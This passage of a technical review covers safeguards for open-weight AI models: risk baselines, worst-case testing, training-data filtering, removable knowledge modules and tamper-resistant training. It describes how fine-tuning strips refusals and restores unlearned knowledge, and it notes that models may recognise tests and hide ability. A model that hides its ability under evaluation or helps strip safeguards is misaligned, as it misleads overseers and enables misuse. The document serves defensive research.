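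Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If five successive releases each raise the best open score by 4 points, the score rises from 58 to 78. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even if the ability becomes seriously dangerous at 75. A developer who also reported the distance from the original 58, or from the danger level, would notice the growing risk. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk for this reason.

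A difference in scores also doesn't show how much more harm a model would do. To work that out, a developer would have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, what other obstacles they would face and how much damage a successful attempt would do. A four-point difference might have no practical effect at one level of ability and a large effect at another.

### Open models have since passed o3

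Open models have clearly overtaken o3 in general ability. Epoch AI puts o3 about 7 points below GPT-5 on its index, which would place o3 near 143. Even the low end of Epoch's uncertainty range for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is higher, at 148.4.

Comparing hacking ability is harder because the tests have changed. In OpenAI's 2025 study, neither o3 nor gpt-oss could finish any of the simulated networks without hints. Kimi K3 has since completed the whole attack on AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts. The networks differ in difficulty, so these results don't show how much open models have improved, but open models have almost certainly passed o3 at hacking too.

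The estimate for biology is less certain because neither Epoch's index nor the hacking results measure it. A model that is much better than o3 overall is probably at least as good at biology, but developers can train a model more thoroughly in some subjects than in others.

None of this makes OpenAI's verdict on gpt-oss wrong, and the model adds less to an attacker's options now that stronger open models are available than it did in August 2025. But the reasoning behind the verdict no longer works for the best new open models. OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below o3, which was below High. The developer of a model that surpasses o3 has to show separately that the model's worst case is below the danger level. Wallace and colleagues expected this difficulty and warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

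The open baseline has also moved. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI for relying on this moving target and on internal frameworks, without external oversight. The claim about oversight is too sweeping where the method is concerned, because METR reviewed it, though the decision to release remained OpenAI's own. Transformer also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. A later developer can cite such models as existing alternatives and report a low marginal risk, even if nobody has established how dangerous those alternatives are.

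Tse and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what should trigger a repeat of the comparison, because a baseline measured on release day can't show how much harm may follow. The developer can still use a new result to guide its next release and warn people who build on the model.

### How worst-case tests mislead

Weak elicitation, meaning a poor attempt to bring out what a model can do, makes the model look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues list several ways their own attempt may have fallen short. Their training data were fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model basic tools, although other researchers have had better results with systems that divide a task among several agents. They also did not restore the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out before training. An attacker who did any of this well might get further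 than OpenAI did.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are better at this across four model families, including gpt-oss. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, but if it does, it could hide some of its ability or refuse more than it would in ordinary use. Training a model to score as highly as possible should bring out some of what it would otherwise hold back, though not necessarily all of it. This is another reason to prefer worst-case tests to prompting alone.

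Other errors make a model seem more dangerous than it is. A model with web access may find the answers online, so OpenAI blocked sites that carried solutions to its hacking challenges and checked for cheating. Questions that leaked into the training data can also inflate a score. Most of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps an attacker would find difficult, and answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it.

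Small differences in score often mean nothing, since some of OpenAI's margins of error were several percentage points wide. Zhang's account of OpenAI's results on tacit biological knowledge puts gpt-oss 1.2 points below the company's frontier closed model, while Wallace and colleagues put their fine-tuned version one point above o3. The two statements may refer to different versions, but neither difference is large enough to support a decision. Tests that are too hard also fail to distinguish between models. When every model scores 0% on a simulated network, the result doesn't show which is more dangerous or how close any of them is to succeeding.

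### Matching the evaluation to the risk

Few developers could repeat what OpenAI did, and for many small models it would waste money. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighing the information an evaluation would provide against the burden it imposes.

Tse and colleagues propose a rough scale for testing and oversight, based on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that surpassed them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. One that matched them would need standard tests, and one well below them would need only simplified tests and self-governance. This scale is weak because its reference point keeps rising. An open model well below the best closed models of late 2026 may still be far more capable than o3, and its developer could use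 the lightest tests even if the model had crossed an absolute danger level.

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights because they were largely designed for closed models. They propose evaluation approaches in proportion to those risks and compare them with what developers do. Of the 37 families of open-weight models they reviewed, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four of their standards (PE1 to PE4), and most met none. Stephen Casper co-wrote both this review and the tampering study by Che and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent. But Dombrowski and colleagues, a separate team, reached a similar view in 2025, when they found no public sign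 that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Companies may run such tests without disclosing them, but then outsiders cannot check the results before the weights are published.

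## Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

A worst-case evaluation can show that a model is too dangerous to publish, but only after the developer has paid to train it. Data filtering removes dangerous material before training begins, so that the model never learns it. An attacker who undoes refusal training gets whatever dangerous knowledge the model has, but if filtering has worked, the attacker still has to teach the model the subject.

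Data filtering can't change a model that has already been trained. Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer may learn that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

### How filtering works

The developer first chooses a domain, such as the parts of virology that could help someone build a biological weapon. Experts then label sample documents as inside or outside that domain. They have to use judgement, because the same paper on how a virus spreads can help a vaccine maker or a terrorist.

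A large model's training data can contain hundreds of millions of documents, and running even a small AI model over all of them is expensive. The first pass is therefore a keyword search for terms typical of the dangerous subject. It runs on ordinary processors and lets most documents through, but it also flags many harmless ones, since a word like "pathogen" appears in hospital leaflets as well as in weapons research.

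A classifier, a small language model trained on the experts' examples, then estimates how likely each flagged document is to be dangerous. The developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold.

The developer then replaces the removed text with harmless documents on the same subject, fresh text from a larger pool, or repeats of the remaining text. Otherwise the model would train on less text, and any loss of ability might come from the smaller quantity rather than from the missing subject.

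The developer then trains the model from scratch and, ideally, trains an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data. Comparing the two shows whether the filter worked on dangerous questions and whether it had side effects on other subjects, most likely in neighbouring fields such as ordinary biology and chemistry.

### What the filter's mistakes cost

A filter can remove a harmless document or miss a dangerous one. Two measures describe how often it makes these mistakes:

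precision = dangerous documents removed ÷ all documents removed

recall = dangerous documents removed ÷ all dangerous documents in the data

Suppose that a developer has 400 million documents, of which 400,000, or one in a thousand, are dangerous. The developer tries the same classifier at two thresholds, with these invented results:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous documents removed | 380,000 | 280,000 |
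| Dangerous documents missed | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 20 million | 400,000 |
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
| Precision | 2% | 41% |

At the low threshold, 98% of what the developer removes is harmless. The removed text is only 5% of the data, however, and other text can replace most of it. The main drawback is that the wrongly removed documents will mostly be about biology and medicine, so the model may become worse at those subjects.

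At the high threshold, the developer keeps almost all the harmless science, but the model trains on 120,000 dangerous documents. In the largest experiment described below, researchers used 24,453 documents to try to teach their filtered models the missing subject. Even the low threshold leaves nearly that many dangerous documents in the data. A developer who cares most about safety will therefore usually accept poor precision to get high recall.

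Using two stages makes high recall harder to reach, because the classifier never sees dangerous documents that the word search missed. If the search catches 95% of the dangerous documents and the classifier confirms 90% of those, the overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The word list therefore has to be broad and cover more than English, since training data contain text in many languages.

### Deep Ignorance

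The most detailed public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The first 500 billion tokens were general web text, and the last 50 billion, used in a final phase, contained more instructional and specialist material.

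To build the word list, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B extract key terms from the 24,453 biology texts that accompany the WMDP benchmark. The list had about 6,000 terms, and they used it to search over 400 million documents, according to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*. Almost 92% of the general documents passed because they contained fewer than two of the terms. To check the rest, the researchers trained a classifier on 198,184 labelled examples. Running it took an estimated 0.83% as much computing as training a model, and the whole filtering process took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

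The researchers built two filtered versions of the data. The stronger filter removed every document containing two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the general text and 9.36% of the final-phase text. The weaker filter treated the general text in the same way but used the classifier on the final phase, where it removed only 4.96%. The researchers filled that gap with documents that the word search had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so the training data still contained plenty of science.

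The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* says the two-stage process removed "only the relevant materials", or 8–9% of the data. But in the paper those percentages are for the word search alone, and O'Brien and colleagues say they deliberately removed too much to miss as little as possible.

O'Brien and colleagues found that someone could score 46% on WMDP, far above chance, by always choosing the longest answer, so scores weren't a reliable measure of what models knew. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared a second test of 1,076 questions. It measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other options, so the model can't pick the right answer by comparing them.

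The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. The researchers found no overall loss on general tests, which covered 53 non-biology subjects, everyday physical reasoning and reading comprehension.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on the collection of 24,453 documents. The attack ran for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up.

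Neither defence won every comparison:

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Reduced the score | Reduced it more |
| Questions without visible options | Chance level | Slightly above filtering |
| Prompts containing 16 worked examples | Some protection | Better protection |
| Automatically generated attack prompts | Better on average | Weaker on average |
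| Fine-tuning on biothreat texts | Resisted up to 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | No change | Quickly stopped working |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | No protection | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer also supplied | Failed | Failed |

The Wikipedia result matters most for ordinary users. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents could accidentally switch off circuit breaking, but could not accidentally restore knowledge that the model never had. Combining the two defences gave better protection against prompts with worked examples and against interference with the model's internal activity.

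O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, then mixed the rewritten documents into the final phase of training. This added no convincing protection, and it often made the filtered models score higher on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the false texts still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

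The protection that 10,000 steps gives depends on what an attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much training, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more. They think good data would be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they estimate that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Truly hazardous data might be harder still to assemble. But, as with stripping refusals, only one attacker has to do this.

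Casper told Oxford that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. That goes further than his paper, which warns that a better attack might succeed. The models were also weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the models passed 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, and did not teach them to follow instructions. The result is good evidence that filtering can keep factual knowledge out of a small model, but weaker evidence of what a much larger model could do with the science left in its training data.

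### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compared six ways of detecting dangerous documents, from a list of names to a large model that checked each document against written rules.

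They ranked the classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The method using a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Chen and colleagues used the smaller model because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus.

A high F1 score can be misleading because it depends on how common dangerous documents are in the test set. The low-threshold filter in the example above removes 95% of dangerous documents and 5% of harmless ones. Its F1 score would be 0.95 on a test set with equal numbers of each, but below 0.04 on the full 400 million documents, because it would remove far more harmless documents (20 million) than dangerous ones.

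Anthropic's experiment had a related problem. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they asked AI models to write harmful and harmless examples and tested the classifiers on those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on these artificial documents. But when Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on documents that the small classifier had flagged, a model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without filtering. They discovered this only by training the models, and they suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

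With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it measures the fall against the 25% that guessing would score:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%.

The model therefore kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The researchers had chosen a threshold that caused no significant loss on harmless tests, including chemistry and biology. A lower threshold could have removed more. Mathematics scores varied too much between thresholds to show a clear effect.

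Chen and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that filtering can reduce dangerous knowledge without much damage. It provides no evidence on tampering, because they did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge. They recommend that future work test this.

### Why filtering may have failed for gpt-oss

OpenAI removed hazardous biology from the pretraining data of gpt-oss, and the result looks much less encouraging. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's worst-case study as finding that the filtering was ineffective. The fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss scored above human experts on long-form answers about biological threats.

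Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on how a developer filters the data. They can't say what OpenAI did differently, because model cards often leave out how much data a developer removed and how much computing the filtering took. O'Brien and colleagues make the same complaint about other leading developers that mention filtering.

The breadth of the filter may be part of the answer. Casper and colleagues reviewed the experiments so far and concluded that filtering out a whole scientific field protects a model more durably than filtering out a niche topic. This makes sense if an attacker can use the model's related knowledge to rebuild what is missing. A model that has learned modern virology and lacks only a few hazardous papers would need little further training to fill the gap. If OpenAI removed only the most hazardous documents, it may have left most of the supporting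 science in place.

Wallace and colleagues also considered a stronger attacker than O'Brien and colleagues did, who fine-tuned their models on one collection of documents for less than a day. A well-funded attacker might train gpt-oss directly for harm, or on general science that also gave it dangerous abilities. A filter that makes retraining ten times harder could still fail against such an attacker.

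The two studies also tested different abilities. O'Brien and colleagues mostly tested whether a model could recognise a correct fact, while OpenAI also set tasks that required long explanations. A model that reasons well may be able to work out some of what it was never taught.

Gpt-oss has 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, but size alone may not explain the difference. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew. The researchers filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which in principle lets a developer keep the harmless parts of a page that also contains dangerous material. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. With filtering, models with 1.8 billion parameters needed 7,000 times as much computing to reach a given level in medicine.

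Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need more extensive filters. If they do, the few dangerous documents a filter misses will matter more as models improve.

### What filtering cannot take away

A model can use information it has never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well once they could read the abstracts.

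The researchers point out that if a model can find the dangerous text with a search tool, a person could also find it without the model. That objection is fair when the answer is a sentence in an abstract, but weaker when it is scattered across dozens of papers that a novice would not understand. A capable agent could find, read and explain those papers, because filtering would remove only what it could recall without searching.

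The same weakness can be useful in a closed model. A company could train one filtered model and let only vetted scientists connect it to a library of sensitive papers. That restriction wouldn't hold for an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can connect the model to any library.

Filtering also affects a model's behavior much less than its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data and then gave their models safety training. Both teams found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

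The two other teams suggested that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues accept this for attitudes, such as rudeness or willingness to help a criminal, but not for technical facts. A model can pick up abusive behaviour from ordinary text without any specialist knowledge, whereas it can't easily work out the details of a laboratory technique that appeared only in a few papers removed from its training data. This distinction fits the experiments so far, but O'Brien and colleagues present it as a hypothesis.

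Offensive cyber skill is hard to filter out because it depends on ordinary programming. Finding a flaw in order to repair it takes most of the skill needed to attack it. Removing hacking guides would take away some techniques, but removing everything useful to a hacker would also remove much of the data that makes the model good at writing code.

General failings, such as poor use of time and tools, held gpt-oss back in OpenAI's hacking tests. Developers work hard to fix these failings for harmless reasons, but each improvement could also make the model better at hacking, and filtering security texts out of the training data would not prevent that.

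Some cyber skills may still be easier to separate than others. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests that detecting attacks and strengthening systems may mainly help defenders, while exploiting flaws and evading detection mainly help attackers. The company, which publishes open-weight models, is offering researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research, including work on whether fine-tuning can improve defensive skills without greatly improving offensive ones.

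### Confining dangerous knowledge to removable parts

Filtering gives a developer one model that lacks the filtered knowledge. If vetted virologists need a version that has it, the developer has to train a second model, which is prohibitively expensive when the model is a leading one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) that produces both versions from one training run.

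GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and its virology module to predict the next token. But the training updates the module more often than the general weights, and sometimes leaves the general weights unchanged, so most of the virology knowledge collects in the module. On ordinary text, the general weights learn as usual, but the researchers occasionally switch on a random module so that the model works well with or without it.

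After training, a developer can delete the virology module and publish the remaining weights, while keeping the complete model on its own servers for approved users. People who download the weights can't switch the module back on, because the published file doesn't contain it.

Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics. When they deleted the module for one topic, the model performed almost exactly like one that had never seen that topic. They then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. Deleting a module removed the ability to predict text on its subject nearly as well as filtering that subject out of the training data did. With four modules to keep or delete, one training run can produce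 16 different models.

The deleted knowledge was also hard to restore by fine-tuning on malicious data, whether the researchers had used GRAM or ordinary filtering. But a model treated with an unlearning method after training recovered the knowledge almost completely, which suggests that the method had hidden it rather than removed it.

GRAM did better than filtering in a test where the researchers hid the labels on half of the training data. Ordinary filtering leaves unlabelled virology in the general text, so the model learns it. GRAM keeps all the modules active during training on unlabelled text, and most of the virology still ends up in the right module. This matters because no developer will label hundreds of millions of documents perfectly. But the researchers hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as those in unusual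 languages or formats.

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using GRAM, filtering and a third method. They scored each model against a baseline trained on all the data. A score of 0.5 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the baseline did halfway through its training. By this measure, all three methods removed more virology knowledge from larger models, and fine-tuning restored less of it.

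This supports the trend that the token-level study found, but both results measure how far a filtered model falls behind an unfiltered model of the same size. Larger unfiltered models are better at virology, so a large filtered model can fall further behind its baseline and still be more capable than a small one. An attacker cares about what the model can do, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their larger filtered models were still better than their smaller ones at the subjects the filtering was meant to remove.

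AE Studio (2026), the company that led the research, describes it less carefully in a press release. Its chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, says a model can't reveal dangerous knowledge that its weights don't contain. That is true in principle, but the experiments don't show that the larger models' weights contained no dangerous knowledge. The release also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who mentioned the research in July 2026 as one of several possibly promising ways to make open-weight models safer.

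Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that this work is at an early stage. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out a task, and nobody has yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the larger gpt-oss model. Success at separating cybersecurity text doesn't show that a much more capable model would be unable to hack.

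*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which Thinking Machines published soon after its open-weight model Inkling, argues that developers may be able to separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. The company relies mainly on *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's filtering experiment for evidence, and calls this an open research question. Its main concern is that a model with strong general reasoning might work out for itself what the developer had removed.

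## Training a finished model to resist modification

Developers can give a finished model further training intended to make its safeguards hard to remove. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dozens of proposed defences by when the defender acts. Some work during fine-tuning, for example by adding safety examples to the data, and others repair the model afterwards. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can use both. Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip them, so only a defence the developer builds in before release can protect an open-weight model.

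### Why refusal training is shallow

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The opening words, such as an apology or an offer to help, therefore usually determine whether the rest of the answer is a refusal. Qi and colleagues showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that ordinary safety training often has most of its effect on the first few tokens, so an attacker who changes how the answer begins meets little resistance later.

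Safety training can suppress unsafe answers beyond their opening tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with a new method that trains in stages. The new method also made models more resistant to attacks that bypass the opening tokens. These attacks differ from fine-tuning, which can change the model's behaviour at every token.

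Refusal training is also shallow in that it leaves most of what the model has learned in place. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Jain and colleagues in which fine-tuning added only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. When the researchers removed the wrapper, the original behaviour returned.

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) found more evidence of this in Llama 2 7B Chat, a small Meta model. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect harmful text from the model's internal activity. The classifier was no more accurate after harmful fine-tuning than before, which suggests that the fine-tuning added no new information about harm and only made use of what the model already had.

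More refusal training didn't help. Rosati and colleagues trained the model to refuse another 10,000 unsafe questions, then attacked it by fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. A separate classifier then rated the harmfulness of its answers at 0.75 on average (higher is worse), compared with 0.47 for the model that got the same attack without the extra training.

### What a defence has to achieve

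Rosati and colleagues define success by the number of training steps an attacker needs. In each step, the attacker shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. If M(t) is the model after t steps of harmful training, g measures how harmful its answers are, and φ is the most harm the defender will accept, then the attack succeeds once

g(M(t)) > φ.

The defender tries to make the smallest such t exceed the attacker's training budget. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a model full of random numbers would pass this test. Nobody could use such a model, so Rosati and colleagues add three conditions. The defended model must keep its ordinary abilities, resist harmful examples that the defender never saw, and still allow fine-tuning for harmless purposes.

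### Unlearning

To make a model unlearn a subject, the developer collects a "forget" set of texts on that subject and a "retain" set of ordinary texts. A simple version of the method then adjusts the weights θ to

minimise L(θ; retain) − λ · L(θ; forget).

L is the model's error in predicting the next token. The minus sign rewards the model for predicting dangerous text badly, and λ sets how much this matters compared with predicting ordinary text well. Other versions instead push the model's internal activity on dangerous text away from the patterns it would need to answer well.

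Unlearning can make a model look safe, but fine-tuning can restore the knowledge it was meant to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues applied a well-known unlearning method called RMU to Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested the model on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. RMU lowered the score from 70.5% to 31.2%. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the average score rose to 64.9%. Che and colleagues saw a similar recovery in their tampering study.

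Rosati and colleagues' experiments suggest a reason. Training a model with the simple objective above changed the weights mostly in the last few layers. The earlier layers still processed harmful text much as before, so an attacker had to repair only the last few.

Some researchers try to replace dangerous knowledge with false beliefs, either by editing particular weights or by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that these edits often fail in new contexts and can disturb related beliefs the developer wanted to keep.

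### Disrupting the model's internal representations

Representation noising, or RepNoise, extends unlearning to all the layers. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that a piece of text produces in the network. Rosati and colleagues wanted the representations of harmful texts to look like random noise, so that harmful fine-tuning would find nothing useful to build on. They minimise

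L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent.

The first term is the model's error on harmless text, and minimizing it keeps the model useful. The last term is the error on harmful text, and its minus sign means that training increases this error, as in simple unlearning. The middle term, which is new, measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise at each layer. The settings α and β control the balance between the terms.

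The noise term made a large difference on Llama 2 7B Chat. After the strongest attacks in the main comparison, which used 10,000 harmful question-and-answer examples, the original model's harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74. Without the noise term, the defended model scored between 0.70 and 0.77, so the defence achieved almost nothing. The full method kept the score at 0.12 or 0.13.

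To check whether depth mattered, the team repeated the defence while preventing some layers from changing. Freezing the first ten of the model's 32 layers made the defence useless, with a score of about 0.73 after an attack. Freezing the last twelve made almost no difference. This supports the idea that a defence has to change how the network processes harmful text from the start.

Circuit breaking, which *Deep Ignorance* compared with filtering, also works on representations. It keeps those of harmless text where they were and pushes those of harmful text away from their old positions. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, argue that it leaves out two useful goals, which are separating harmful representations from harmless ones and gathering the harmful ones together. Their method, Triplet, pursues both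 with a formula that engineers first developed for recognising faces:

loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m).

Here a is the representation being trained, p is one it should be close to, n is one it should be far from, and d is the distance between two representations. The loss falls to zero once a is closer to p than to n by at least the margin m. With a margin of 0.5, a representation that is 0.4 from p and 0.6 from n has a loss of 0.3, so training continues to move it.

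For a harmful text, p is the average of the model's new harmful representations, and n is the text's representation in the original model. For a harmless text, p is its original representation, and n is the harmful average. The model therefore ends up representing all harmful requests alike, which makes a detailed answer to any one of them harder to produce. The margin also makes training more stable. A related method, RepBend, rewards distance without limit, so its developers have to choose carefully when to stop training.

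Simko and colleagues add a small attacking network inside the model during training. This network searches for harmful representations that resemble harmless ones, which give the defence harder cases to learn from.

Simko and colleagues report that, on Llama 3 8B, attacks on the model's input representations succeeded 5% of the time with Triplet, compared with 29% with earlier methods that also work on representations. A strong automated prompt attack succeeded 0% of the time with Triplet, compared with 14% with the same methods. These are good results against attacks that do not change the weights, but the researchers did not design Triplet to resist fine-tuning.

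### Training against simulated attackers

None of these objectives includes an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Henderson and colleagues proposed adding one in 2023, for older language models of a type called BERT that classify text rather than write it. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted the idea to models that write text. They call their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance, and it minimises

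λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

In the first term, attack(θ) is the set of weights an attacker would have after fine-tuning the model. L_TR measures how useful those weights would be to the attacker, and E is an average over many simulated attacks. The second term penalises damage to the model's ordinary abilities. The two λ values set how much each term counts. The developer therefore trains the released weights according to how the model would behave after an attack.

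Before this training starts, the developer applies an ordinary unlearning safeguard, which turns the representations of dangerous text into noise. One round of TAR for dangerous biology then works as follows:

1. The developer saves the current weights θ and sets aside a batch of dangerous biology text for scoring.
2. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for 64 steps to restore the missing knowledge.
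3. At regular points along the way, the developer scores the attacked model on the batch of dangerous text and works out which changes to its weights would have made it less useful.
4. The developer goes back to the saved weights and measures two things on ordinary text: how well the model predicts the next token, and how far its representations have moved since the initial safeguard.
5. In the outer loop, the developer combines the results of steps 3 and 4 into one small change to the saved weights, and the next round begins from there.

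Step 5 relies on an approximation. The developer assumes that a change that helps the attacked model will also help if made before the attack, because calculating exactly how a small change to θ would affect the model after 64 steps of attack takes too much computation.

The choice of L_TR turned out to be important. Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps of an attack, but the error soon fell and the attacker recovered. They switched to maximising entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is about the next token:

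H = −Σ p · log p.

The sum runs over every possible next token, and p is the probability that the model gives it. If there were only four possible tokens, H would be 0 when the model gave one of them a probability of 1, and about 1.39 when it gave all four the same probability. TAR sets L_TR to −H so that an attacked model's next-token probabilities stay as even as possible on dangerous text. With this choice, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step of its attack.

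Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds for each of three dangerous subjects, then attacked the models. These are the average scores on the WMDP questions, with an unlearning method called LLMU for comparison:

| Subject | Original model | LLMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
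| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The simulated attacks lasted only 64 steps, yet the protection held fairly consistently for 500. Qi and colleagues were the first to notice that by 1,000 steps, it depended on the order of the attacker's training examples.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals and offered little practical protection. In the refusal version, the simulated attacker trains the model to comply with harmful requests, and L_TR rewards the model for still preferring to refuse. After real attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time according to the paper's table (61.7% according to its text), compared with 72.5% for the model with ordinary refusal training.

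Other researchers have since developed the approach. Casper and colleagues list *AntiDote* (2025), by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, among the methods that train a model under simulated tampering. Its subtitle calls the method bi-level adversarial training, meaning that the attacker's training problem sits inside the defender's, as in TAR. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes making the simulated attacks larger. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen signs that this might work, as their defence lasted longer each time they lengthened the inner loop, in stages from 8 steps to 64.

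Two methods from 2025 also prepare the model to resist harmful fine-tuning. *Token Buncher* (2025) describes one of them, SEAM, as using a training objective with three terms. The first trains the model to refuse harmful requests, the second preserves its harmless abilities, and the third reshapes the model so that harmful fine-tuning works poorly.

*CTRAP* (2025) makes the model collapse into producing only meaningless text when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. The collapse is not supposed to happen during harmless fine-tuning. The paper claims better protection than earlier defences on two 7-billion-parameter models. A collapse ruins the attacker's fine-tuned copy and wastes the training run, but the attacker can start again from the original download with different data or settings.

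### Slowing down all training

A developer can also leave the model's knowledge alone and make its weights difficult to train. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked out how far this approach can go.

Training is like walking downhill on a landscape where height represents the model's error. On gentle ground, the trainer can take long steps. In a steep, narrow valley, long steps overshoot the bottom and land higher up the other side, so the trainer has to take shorter ones. If the landscape is shaped like a simple bowl, the best methods that look only at the slope need at least about

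k = √(2L · D² / ε) − 1

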